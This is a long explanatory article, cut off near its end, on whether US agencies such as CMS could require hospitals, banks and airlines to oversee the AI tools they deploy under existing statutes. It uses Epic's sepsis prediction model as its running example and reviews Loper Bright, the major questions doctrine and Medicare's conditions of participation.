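# Regulating the organizations that deploy AI rather than those that build it

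## Deployers, developers and the powers agencies already hold

Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) can fall on the companies that build AI systems or on the organizations that use them. In the United States, many of the organizations that use AI already answer to a federal agency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airlines, Medicare pays hospitals only if they meet its conditions, and federal examiners inspect banks. Congress passed the main statutes behind these powers long before today's AI existed. The agencies may still be able to use them to make hospitals, banks and airlines oversee their own AI and train their staff, without a new act of Congress. That depends on the wording of each statute and on how much control the user has over an AI tool's performance.

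One example is a common hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that kills more patients when treatment is delayed. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, supplies hospitals with a model that reads each patient's record every 15 minutes and scores their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were running the second version in August 2025.

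In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe what Epic and Mass General Brigham each did when Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US, was considering using Epic's sepsis model. Epic had first built the model on data from three other health systems, choosing the type of model, the training settings and the inputs, such as age, laboratory values and vital signs. Mass General Brigham matched each input to its own records and trained the model on about 250,000 of its own patient encounters. It then ran the model for five and a half months, storing the scores without showing them to doctors or nurses.

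The silent test covered 198,494 encounters. At the score that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases. It also flagged about a fifth of all encounters, and only about one flag in nine was right. The hospital decides whether that is good enough to use. It also picks the score that triggers an alert, finds the nurses to answer it, and tells its doctors how far to rely on it. Epic decides what goes into the next version and when to release it.

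Epic cannot control everything that affects how well its sepsis model works. Wong and colleagues studied the second version across 227,091 encounters at four health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would miss more cases. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour until the laboratory returns a complete blood count, and only the hospital can speed up its laboratory. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the criteria for it by the time the count came back.

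In this example Epic is the developer, an organization that builds an AI system or supplies it to others. Mass General Brigham is the deployer, an organization that uses an AI system in its own work. Some state laws now use the same terms. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* chapter, in force since January 2026, defines a deployer as "a person who deploys an artificial intelligence system for use in this state" and a developer as a person who develops a system that is sold, given or otherwise provided in Texas. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* makes a similar distinction for automated tools that affect decisions on lending, health care and several other matters. The EU AI Act does too, but calls the developer a "provider".

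A firm can be both developer and deployer, as when a bank builds its own credit model and uses it to make loans. Firms that adapt someone else's tool are harder to classify. In Colorado, a firm that substantially modifies a tool can become its developer, with exceptions for some internal uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). If local training of the kind Mass General Brigham did ever counted as substantial modification, a hospital could acquire a developer's duties by taking that precaution.

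### Four existing powers

The most direct power is licensing or certification. An airline cannot fly paying passengers without an operating certificate from the FAA. The certificate carries continuing duties, such as crew training, and the FAA can suspend or revoke it. States hold the licensing power over hospitals and doctors.

Federal health agencies regulate mostly through money. No general federal law requires hospitals to join Medicare, but those that want its payments must meet health and safety requirements called the conditions of participation. Few hospitals could do without the payments, so in practice the conditions are almost as binding as a license.

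A hospital can show that it meets those conditions through accreditation, in which a private body certifies that an organization meets the body's standards. The best-known hospital accreditor is the Joint Commission. If Medicare has approved the accreditor's program, it accepts accreditation as proof that the hospital meets Medicare's conditions, an arrangement called deemed status. Accreditors can require more than Medicare does, so they have some room to set requirements for AI before the government does. However, a hospital that dislikes the extra requirements can switch to another accreditor or have state inspectors assess it instead.

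Federal examiners visit each bank, usually every 12 or 18 months, and can read its internal records. An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA), a formal written demand that the bank correct it. If the bank does nothing, its regulator can order it to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice", a term Congress left undefined. Examiners can ask how a bank tests the model behind its lending decisions even if no rule mentions AI.

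Medicare's infection control rule shows how one of these powers works. The Social Security Act lists what an institution must do to count as a hospital, including meeting any other requirements that the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds necessary for patients' health and safety. Under that provision, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires each hospital to appoint a qualified person to run an infection control program, to document the program and to train staff in it. Inspectors, often from a state agency acting for CMS, visit the hospital, watch and question the staff, and read the documents. They write up any violation, and the hospital must respond with a plan to correct it. If a serious violation continues, CMS can end the hospital's Medicare agreement and stop the payments. The rule doesn't cover the makers of antibiotics or disinfectants,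 who answer to other agencies. Health care has long regulated the makers of products separately from their users.

### Rules and guidance

The infection control requirement binds hospitals because it is a legislative rule, a regulation with the force of law. To make one, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to the important ones and publish a final text. The agency also needs a statute that authorizes the rule, and a court can strike the rule down if it exceeds what the statute allows. An agency can issue guidance, a statement of its views or expectations, much faster, but guidance does not bind anyone by itself.

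The Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance of this kind on December 3, in a memo that tells prosecutors how to judge the compliance programs of companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, told executive agencies to use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that the order adopts the existing statutory definition of AI and leaves the old term in statutes and earlier regulations, so the two terms cover the same systems.

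*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the memo "creates no new legal obligations", but companies will probably still read it closely. Prosecutors may ask a company under investigation which tools it uses to track risks, what its AI has permission to do, and how managers learn of incidents and respond to them. They may also give credit for a sensible program that failed to prevent the misconduct. Companies that might face a prosecutor therefore have a reason to keep such records, while others can ignore the memo without legal consequences. Guidance is also easier to undo than a legislative rule, because a new administration can withdraw a memo in a day, while repealing a rule generally takes another round of notice and comment.

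### The sample requirement

"Oversee your AI" is too vague to hold up against a statute. A hypothetical rule with definite duties is easier to test, and the one used from here on, the sample requirement, has five. A hospital, bank or airline under it would have to:

- name an officer who is responsible for its use of AI
- keep an inventory of the AI tools it uses
- test each tool locally, on its own patients, customers or operations
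- train the staff who work with the tools
- keep records of incidents that involve them.

All five concern what a deployer controls. A hospital could meet them without opening up Epic's model or getting a federal agency's approval before switching it on. For the sepsis model, the inventory would show whether the hospital runs the first or second version, and the hospital would use local testing to decide where to set the alert. Training would have to cover false alarms and how little a missing score means for patients in their first hour. Incident records would identify the cases the model missed, and the officer would have to act on them.

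Local testing is likely to be the expensive part, and it yields the least information at hospitals with few patients. Mass General Brigham's group includes two critical access hospitals, a Medicare category for small, mostly rural hospitals. By the definition used to train the group's model, these two hospitals had 102 sepsis cases during the silent test, compared with 3,354 at the two academic centers. Dutta and colleagues summarized the model's precision (the share of its flags that are right) in a single figure across all alert settings. They estimated that figure at between 0.24 and 0.26 for the academic centers and between 0.09 and 0.18 for the two small hospitals, so the model looks worse at the small hospitals, but it is hard to tell by how much. A small hospital testing alone would have even less data. A workable rule might have to let such hospitals pool their results or borrow staff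 from a larger system.

### Deployers first or developers first

The fullest early case for using existing powers is *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, published in June 2024 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and Governing for Impact, a regulatory policy group. In it, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues set out more than 80 steps that agencies could take under existing statutes. They expected no comprehensive AI law from Congress, despite its many hearings. The report covers the White House and the labor, education, housing and financial agencies, but has no chapter on health or aviation. It also doesn't assess how each step would fare in court, and soon after it was published, the Supreme Court's decision in Loper Bright ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Axios added at the time that the agencies were short of staff and money,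 and that a Republican administration could undo the work. The report's point about waiting for new statutes still holds up, though. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, with a duty of care for both developers and deployers, and repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) recounts. The Republican White House now also supports using existing regulators. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to rely on them rather than create a new rulemaking body for AI, but its main aim is to speed up the use of AI, and it proposes nothing like the sample requirement.

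Those who would start with developers can point to the same sepsis model. Epic can change one design and reach hundreds of hospitals, while hospitals that each test it repeat much of the same work. Hospitals also depend on performance figures that they did not produce, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models did worse in outside studies than in the company's own reports. The first version of the sepsis model counted antibiotics among its inputs, which is awkward for an early warning because a doctor who orders them already suspects an infection. Dutta and colleagues cite one evaluation in which that version did no better than chance on scores from before treatment began. Only Epic could redesign the model, and Wong and colleagues found the second version better at all four of their sites. The chance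 that the model ranked a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it ranged across sites from 65% to 84% for the first version and from 82% to 92% for the second. Every site had also tuned the new version on its own patients, so it is unclear from the study how much of the gain came from Epic's changes.

Regulating developers first would go well beyond present federal policy. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks the makers of the most advanced models to cooperate voluntarily on security, but does not require them to get a license or have their models cleared in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A binding rule on developers would also leave part of the sepsis problem unsolved. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, but more than 100 health care organizations were still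 using the first in August 2025. A rule on Epic would not have made them switch unless it required Epic to withdraw the old version.

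## What Loper Bright changed for agency rules

If an agency adopted the sample requirement, a hospital, bank or airline could sue, and a judge would have to decide whether Congress had given the agency the power to impose it. Courts had usually sided with the agency when a statute was unclear, but the Supreme Court changed that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The dispute resembled one over AI oversight because an agency had ordered fishing businesses to pay for the monitoring of their own operations, though the statute did not expressly provide for this.

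### The herring boats

The Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976 governs fishing in federal waters. Regional councils draw up a plan for each fishery, and the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), turns the plans into binding rules. A plan may require boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. The Act requires foreign vessels to pay for their observers. Vessels in certain quota programs and in the North Pacific must also pay, though Congress capped their fees at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. The Act has no provision requiring Atlantic herring boats to pay, and the government once paid for their observers.

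In 2020 the fisheries service adopted a rule with the goal of putting a monitor on half of the herring trips by boats with certain permits. If the service decided that a trip needed a monitor but did not supply one, the boat's owner had to hire one, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The service expected this to cut owners' returns by as much as 20%. Several family businesses sued. They accepted that the service could put monitors on their boats but denied that it could make them pay for the monitors.

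Both sides had a plausible reading of the Act. The owners argued that Congress had made some boats pay for observers and had left herring boats out. In the government's favor, businesses normally bear the cost of complying with a rule, and the Act allows penalties for owners who fail to pay for observer services. Two federal appeals courts upheld the rule. One of them, the D.C. Circuit in Washington, found the Act unclear on this point, which was nearly enough to decide the case under the law at the time.

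### From Chevron to Loper Bright

That law came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat all the equipment at one plant as a single source. The Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's reading in two steps. It first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If Congress had, its answer was final. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, judges had to accept any "permissible" agency reading, even if they would have read the statute differently or the agency had changed its own reading. The Court later justified this by presuming that when Congress leaves a statute unclear, it wants the agency to settle the meaning.

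The Supreme Court took the fishing cases only to decide whether to keep this approach, and on June 28, 2024, six justices overruled Chevron. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them, which requires courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts reasoned that Congress often leaves a statute unclear by accident, so a gap doesn't show that Congress wanted an agency to fill it. Even an unclear statute has one best meaning, he wrote, and judges must work it out for themselves. If an agency's reading "is not the best, it is not permissible", even if it is reasonable.

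Suppose a statute requires companies to train staff who operate "equipment", and an agency decides the word includes software that gives advice. Under Chevron, the agency would have won if that reading was reasonable. Now a judge who finds the narrower reading slightly better has to rule against the agency, however useful the training might be.

### What agencies keep

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left a choice to the agency. Roberts's opinion gives several examples. Congress may tell an agency to define a term. It required reports of nuclear facility defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", for instance, and left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase. Congress may also let an agency fill in the details of a program, or limit the agency only by a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". The judge still decides how far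 the delegation extends and checks that the agency had good reasons for what it chose within those limits.

For the sample requirement, the wording of the delegation therefore matters more than whether the statute mentions AI. If Congress told an agency to set appropriate safety standards for hospitals, the agency has a good argument that it can write a standard for a hazard nobody foresaw when the law passed. An undefined term, such as "unsafe or unsound practice" in banking law, is harder to classify. Flexible wording also gives an agency less support where Congress has dealt with the same subject in detail, which was a problem for Medicare's nursing home staffing rule in 2025.

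Many statutes also let an agency make whatever rules it needs to carry out the law, without naming a subject. Hickman and Wildermuth, in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, call this a general or "housekeeping" delegation. In a specific delegation, Congress names the subject of the rules, as it did when it told the health department to set criteria for certifying health plans. Hickman and Wildermuth argue that courts should allow agencies discretion under specific delegations and hybrids of the two types, but that judges should decide for themselves what the statute means when an agency has only a housekeeping power.

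The Supreme Court has not adopted this distinction, and it treated the two types alike under Chevron. If courts do adopt it, an AI duty will be much more likely to survive a legal challenge if it is based on a provision about staff training or patient safety than on a general power to make rules.

Agencies also keep most of their authority over facts, such as whether local testing of a sepsis model leads to fewer missed cases, and over policy, such as whether the benefit is worth the cost. Courts must defer to the agency on both if it has evidence and explains its reasoning. Judges decide questions of law themselves, such as whether the word "safety" in a statute covers software.

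An agency's view of the law can still persuade a judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 decision that Loper Bright endorsed, the weight of that view depends on how carefully the agency considered the matter, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. A reading can be especially useful to a court if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept it since. A new AI duty under the Medicare law of 1965 would have no such history, so the agency would have to rely on its practical knowledge of how hospitals work. Roberts accepted that such knowledge can make an agency's view more informative.

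Loper Bright left in place earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under Chevron, but it is unclear how much this protects. An essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog compares decisions from the Sixth and Ninth Circuit federal appeals courts and describes a tension between protecting only the specific actions that courts upheld and reading the protection more broadly. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) also treats the question as unresolved. For AI, older rulings will mostly help an agency whose new duty slightly extends one that a court has already approved.

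### The monitor rule after the decision

The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts without deciding whether herring boats had to pay for monitors. In July 2025, William Smith, a federal trial judge in Rhode Island, upheld the same rule without Chevron in *Relentless Inc. v. U.S. Department of Commerce*. The Act has a catch-all that lets a fishery plan include other measures that are "necessary and appropriate" to conserve and manage the fishery, and Smith held that Congress had delegated broad discretion "in no uncertain terms". He agreed with the boat owners that these words do not let the government do whatever it wants at sea, but he found the limits elsewhere, chiefly in the Act's national standards for fishery plans, and concluded that the rule stayed within them.

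The owners appealed, and their lawyers argued in the New Civil Liberties Alliance's *After Ending Chevron Deference, NCLA Asks First Circuit* (2025) that a statute's silence gives an agency no power. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce* (2026). The D.C. Circuit heard the companion case again in November 2024, and Saving Seafood (2024), a fishing industry news service, reported that the judges appeared to see enough support for the rule in the statute. The two sides there were still arguing in May 2026 over how broadly to read a catch-all clause, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Update from Loper Bright* (2026). The foundation is a free-market group, and one of its lawyers, Ryan Mulvey, is lead counsel for the fishermen.

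The answer matters beyond fishing because the Medicare provision behind the infection control rule is also a catch-all at the end of a list and also uses the word "necessary". If the appeals courts accept Smith's reasoning, that would strengthen the case for an AI duty under similar wording but not settle it.

The government may drop the monitor rule before the courts finish reviewing it. On May 1, 2026, the head of NOAA Fisheries wrote to the New England council, asking it to revise and perhaps withdraw the rule. The agency head called the provisions "unused" (Saving Seafood, 2026) and warned that the Commerce Secretary might step in if the council refused, according to E&E News' *NOAA Fisheries wants to ditch Atlantic herring monitors*. The letter cited an executive order on the seafood industry and did not mention the end of Chevron. A later administration could likewise repeal an AI duty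 even if the courts had upheld it.

### How agencies have fared since

The most detailed count of later cases is *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026), published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors strong regulation. It covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. The courts accepted the agency's reading of the statute in 52 of them, or 57%. An earlier study put the rate under Chevron at about 77%.

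The results varied widely with how the court approached the statute, as these figures from Goodwin and Holm show:

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency's reading accepted |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier ruling had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 |
| The wording was clear | 19 | 4 |
| Congress had delegated discretion to the agency | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading and considered Skidmore | 15 | 8 |
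| The court chose the best reading without Skidmore | 34 | 19 |

Agencies won nearly every case in which the court found a delegation. Skidmore made no visible difference to the outcomes. The figures don't prove that pointing to a delegation wins cases, because a judge who already favors the agency may be more willing to find one. Courts still struck down a few of the rules behind these wins for other reasons. The sample also includes disputes over terms such as "crime of child abuse", which have little in common with a hospital's safety duties. A new rule may do worse than average because the agency cannot point to long practice.

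The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) contrasts two 2024 rulings on employers from the same federal appeals court, which show how much a statute's wording matters. Congress had told the Labor Department to define which white-collar employees are exempt from overtime pay, and in *Mayfield* the court upheld a minimum salary for the exemption. In *Restaurant Law Center*, a trial court had used Chevron to uphold a limit on how much side work employers could assign to staff paid the lower wage for tipped workers. After Loper Bright, the appeals court struck down the limit because it was not based on the best reading of the law.

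Lawyers still disagree about how much Loper Bright changed. Some early critics expected it to severely weaken regulation, and Hickman and Wildermuth cite a prediction that it would destabilize regulatory programs for years. The fall in agencies' success rate in court supports that view, as does the Eighth Circuit's September 2025 decision to throw out an Energy Department rule on electric vehicles (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2025). The foundation's reply to Goodwin and Holm, *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), welcomes the lower rate as a sign that judges are doing their job. Mulvey argues in *Ryan Mulvey on Loper's Impact on Rulemaking* (2026) that the larger effect so far has been inside agencies, which now draft rules with a skeptical judge in mind. If he is right, counts of court cases understate the change because they leave out the rules that agencies never proposed.

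Others think little has changed except the vocabulary. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) pointed out that courts must still defer to agencies' findings of fact and discretionary decisions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2025) reported that in 2025 the D.C. Circuit accepted an energy regulator's reading of a statute, the same reading it had earlier upheld under Chevron. In *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, Lucero (2026) reported that a Justice Department lawyer said in January 2026 that appeals courts had mostly sided with agencies. Gluck and colleagues, in *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, found that the decision had not yet substantially unsettled health care law.

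For duties on deployers, the modest reading fits best where Congress named a subject and left the standard open, while the severe reading is closer to the truth where an agency has to stretch a definition written for something else. Agencies will often be tempted to do this because most existing statutes predate today's AI.

The Trump administration is also using the decision to repeal rules. Executive Order 14219 directs agencies to rescind regulations that rest on anything other than the best reading of a statute, and *Trump bets Chevron's fall lets him rewrite rules for imperiled wildlife* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the administration is relying on Loper Bright to rewrite protections for endangered species. The law on delegation may also change again. In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard *Beaird v. United States*, a case about deference to the commission that writes federal sentencing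 guidelines. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026) reported that Justice Gorsuch raised doubts at oral argument about delegations that Congress only implied, though most of the justices seemed reluctant to disturb the precedent at issue.

### Major questions

An agency with a good argument from the statute's text can still lose if it claims too much power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts demand clear authorization from Congress before an agency can make decisions of vast economic or political significance, especially if it has never used the power that way. The Supreme Court first relied on the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022.

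The latest form of the major questions doctrine comes from *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on most of the country's trading partners under a 1977 emergency law that lets presidents "regulate" imports, and the government had collected more than $200 billion. Six justices held that the law does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts treated the case as a major question because no earlier president had used the law for tariffs in its half century, and because Trump claimed the power to set tariffs of any amount for any length of time.

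Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Roberts on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. In The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the law professor Ronald Levin argues that the doctrine may now matter less, partly because Barrett described it as just an ordinary way of reading statutes. But more than three justices may support the doctrine. The dissenters would have upheld the tariffs partly because presidents have broad authority in foreign affairs, an argument that would not help an agency defend a domestic rule on hospital software.

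The sample requirement looks small by comparison. Agencies already require many of these organizations to train staff and keep records, and none of the five duties would ban an AI tool. A duty is also more likely to survive in court if it is close to the agency's usual work. On the same day in January 2022, the Court blocked a vaccinate-or-test rule for large employers in general but allowed, in *Biden v. Missouri*, a vaccination rule for staff at facilities that Medicare and Medicaid pay.

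The risk would grow if an agency presented its rule as national AI policy, or if local testing cost so much that many hospitals gave up their tools. Challengers would then point out that Congress has debated AI for years without passing a comprehensive law. An agency would be wiser to justify each duty by a harm it already regulates, such as a missed diagnosis or a bad loan.

### Reasons, procedure and late challenges

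An agency with a clear power must still justify how it uses that power. Courts set aside rules that are "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion, so the agency must examine the evidence, explain its choice and respond to serious objections. Agencies also have duties when a statute uses a flexible word such as "appropriate". Roberts cited *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) to show that the word gives agencies discretion, but the EPA lost that case because it had ignored cost when it decided that regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary".

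Local testing would probably be the hardest part of the sample requirement to justify, because small hospitals see so few sepsis cases. An agency that made each of them test alone would have to explain what it expected them to learn and why it had not let them pool their results.

Under notice and comment, a court can also strike down a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, because the public had no fair chance to comment on the changes. Hospitals may replace their AI tools while the agency is still reading comments, so a rule that describes duties is likely to last longer than one that lists particular technologies.

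An agency can avoid the procedure by issuing guidance or an interpretive rule, which explains what the agency thinks existing law already requires. But courts give an interpretive rule at most persuasive weight under Skidmore, and if an agency enforces guidance as though it were binding, a court can treat it as a legislative rule that skipped the required steps. The law professor Gwendolyn Savitz has examined whether agencies will use guidance and interpretive rules more often after Loper Bright, in an article that the Americans for Prosperity Foundation describes.

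A rule that survives its first lawsuit can still face another many years later. Three days after Loper Bright, the Supreme Court decided a case that Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, had brought against a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit card fees. Plaintiffs generally have six years to sue over a federal rule. Most appeals courts had counted those years from the date the agency issued the rule, but the Supreme Court held that they begin when the rule first harms the plaintiff. In 2025 the trial court struck down the fee rule, and NFIB (2026), a small-business lobby, has since cited that decision in its brief against the monitor rule.

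A bank that opens ten years after an AI duty takes effect could therefore challenge it as if it were new. For some agencies, Congress has set shorter deadlines that run from the date of the agency's decision, and Corner Post does not extend them. For example, challengers generally have 60 days to contest an FAA order.

### The questions in order

Goodwin and Holm found that courts have not settled on a systematic way to apply Loper Bright, and some judges skip steps. A lawyer checking a new AI duty for deployers could still work through the law in roughly this order:

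1. Which provision does the agency rely on, and does it cover this kind of organization and this kind of duty?
2. Has a court already decided what the provision means? A ruling in the agency's favor still counts if it relied on Chevron.
3. Is the wording clear? If so, the judge applies it, and in the 91 cases clear wording usually defeated the agency.
4. If the wording leaves room, did Congress leave the choice to the agency? A named subject and a word such as "appropriate" both help, but the duty must stay within the limits that Congress set.
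5. If Congress did not delegate the choice, is the agency's reading the best one? Under Skidmore, careful reasoning and a consistent record can help to persuade the judge.
6. Is the claimed power so large and so new that a court would demand clearer authorization from Congress?
7. Did the agency use notice and comment, or is it trying to impose a binding duty through guidance?
8. Did the agency support each part of the duty with evidence, weigh the costs and answer the main objections, well enough to withstand a challenge years later?

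## Medicare's conditions for hospitals and nursing homes

If Medicare adopted the sample requirement for hospitals, the legal basis would be the catch-all provision that already supports its infection control rule. That provision is the last of nine items in the definition of a hospital in section 1861(e) of the Social Security Act, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *Part E—Miscellaneous Provisions*. The earlier items include keeping clinical records on all patients, having bylaws for physicians, providing 24-hour nursing and having an overall plan and budget. The ninth requires a hospital to meet "such other requirements as the Secretary finds necessary" to protect "the health and safety of individuals who are furnished services" there.

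This wording helps the agency because it refers to what the Health Secretary *finds* necessary, which leaves much of the judgment to the department. It also names a subject, so the clause is more than a housekeeping power. The clause protects all of a hospital's patients, including those Medicare doesn't pay for, but no one else. It would therefore be hard to apply to software that a hospital uses to screen job applicants or collect unpaid bills.

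The 1965 law that created Medicare also bans federal interference with health care providers. The Social Security Administration's *Prohibition Against Any Federal Interference* gives the full text of the ban, now 42 U.S.C. 1395. Nothing in the Medicare title authorizes federal officials to exercise "any supervision or control over the practice of medicine" or over how providers deliver medical services. The ban also covers the "selection, tenure, or compensation" of a provider's officers and employees, and the provider's "administration or operation".

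Courts have not read the last part literally. Doing so would rule out nearly every condition of participation, since Medicare can hardly require fire safety or infection control without some control over how a hospital operates. Courts have had to decide how much the catch-all permits and what the ban still forbids, and the most important case so far was about vaccines.

### The staff vaccination condition

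On November 5, 2021, CMS added a condition that required hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, with medical and religious exemptions. Several states sued, and lower courts blocked the rule in about half the country. On January 13, 2022, in *Biden v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the rule take effect. This is the only case in which the Court has addressed the hospital catch-all, according to *AHA Submits Comments on CMS Proposed Rule on Prohibiting 'Sex-Rejecting Procedures'* (2026), a letter about a later proposal from the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main lobby.

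The majority began with the statute's text. It reasoned that the Secretary's "most basic function", as quoted in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report Biden v. Missouri 21A240*, is to ensure that providers protect their patients' health and safety, and that a rule meant to stop staff from infecting patients fell easily within that function.

Much of the opinion, though, described conditions the department had already set. These covered how soon after admission someone must examine a patient, how hospitals obtain organs for transplant, and which tasks a physician may delegate. The Court added that the Secretary "routinely imposes conditions of participation" about the qualifications and duties of health workers, including a rule that hospitals train staff in infection control. The justices conceded that compulsory vaccination went further than earlier infection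 rules, but the department had never faced an infection problem on that scale.

The majority also rejected the states' argument based on the ban in section 1395, because their reading would have made nearly every existing condition unlawful.

Justice Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, read the catch-all in light of the items listed before it. He concluded that it covers only "administrative requirements like those that precede it", such as clinical records and bylaws, and that a vaccine mandate is different in kind. Most of the sample requirement would fit even this narrow reading fairly well. A named officer, an inventory and incident records look much more like bylaws and clinical records than like a vaccine mandate, though local testing fits less well.

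*Biden v. Missouri* remains valid after *Loper Bright* because the majority did not rely on *Chevron*, and both 2025 nursing home decisions treated it as good law. It is a limited precedent for AI because the Court was deciding emergency requests and relied on the pandemic in its reasoning. No comparable emergency would justify a condition on AI, so CMS would have to rely more on its long practice of requiring training and internal programs.

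### The nursing home staffing numbers

In May 2024, CMS relied on a similar catch-all provision to issue a staffing rule for nursing homes, and it lost in two courts. The rule required every home to have a registered nurse on site 24 hours a day and to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides.

The nursing home clause, which Congress wrote in 1987, lets the Secretary add requirements for residents' health, safety and well-being. But Congress set a staffing standard itself in the same law. A home must use a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours a day, and its nursing must be "sufficient to meet the nursing needs of its residents".

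In *American Health Care Association v. Kennedy* (April 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas held that CMS had in effect replaced Congress's requirement of at least eight hours of registered nurse coverage a day with a requirement of 24. CMS argued that 24 hours is "at least" eight, but the judge answered that those words let a nursing home exceed the minimum, not an agency raise it. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, a home could obey the statute and still break the rule. The court also rejected the rule's hourly staffing minimums, because Congress had tied staffing to residents' needs and CMS applied the same figures however sick the residents were.

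Two months later, in *Kansas v. Kennedy* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Iowa agreed with the earlier court's reasoning about the 24-hour nurse but not about the hourly minimums. Judge Leonard Strand wrote that an agency may put a number on a general standard. The Supreme Court had approvingly cited a rule requiring dietitians to complete 900 hours of supervised practice, although Congress had only told nursing homes to meet residents' dietary needs. Strand still struck down the hourly minimums under the major questions doctrine, because the catch-all provision did not clearly authorize such a large change. The staffing requirements would cost around $43 billion and might close many homes, 38 states had their own standards, and Congress had never adopted similar minimums.

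Strand found the question close. CMS was using a broad power it had often used before, which counted in its favor. The department had rejected staffing ratios in 1974, 1980 and 2016, but Strand noted that it may have done so because it lacked evidence, not because it doubted its authority.

The AI duties avoid the main problem in these cases because Congress has set no standard for AI in either the hospital or the nursing home provisions, so CMS would not be replacing one. Both courts also described rules they would accept, several of which resemble the sample requirement. Both approved of the rule requiring a nursing home to designate a trained "infection preventionist". The Iowa court treated requirements for "certain qualifications, vaccinations, trainings" as ordinary, in contrast to a fixed number of staff per resident. The Texas court thought CMS could probably specify how a home should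 analyze its residents' needs.

The court in Strand also left in force a stronger version of the facility assessment, in which a nursing home documents the resources it needs to care for its residents and reviews that assessment every year. This requirement is the closest thing in these cases to local testing, but the ruling is weak support because the plaintiffs did not argue that CMS lacked the power to require the assessment, so the court did not have to examine that power.

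A lawyer for the hospitals would also point out that Congress told nursing homes to run an infection control program, so CMS was filling in the details when it required a preventionist, whereas the hospital list mentions neither infection control nor software. But this means that the infection control condition for hospitals also rests on the catch-all, and the Supreme Court called that condition "most pertinent" when it upheld the vaccine rule.

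A 2025 statute also bars the department from enforcing the staffing minimums until September 30, 2034, and CMS repealed them in December 2025 in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards*.

Nursing homes could in principle get the same AI duties as hospitals. The catch-all provision for nursing homes is at least as broad as the one for hospitals, since it adds "well-being" to health and safety. Medicare's conditions would also reach most homes, because 97.8% of them take part in the program. CMS might not need a separate AI program, because it could ask homes to cover their AI tools in the annual facility assessment. It would have to keep the costs down, though, since any expensive rule could lead to the closures that worried Strand.

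### Drug prices in television advertisements

The department also has general powers to make rules for running its programs. One provision covers rules "necessary to the efficient administration" of the Secretary's functions, and another covers rules needed to administer Medicare. In 2019 CMS relied on both provisions to require drug companies to state list prices in television advertisements. It hoped public embarrassment would bring prices down and save Medicare money.

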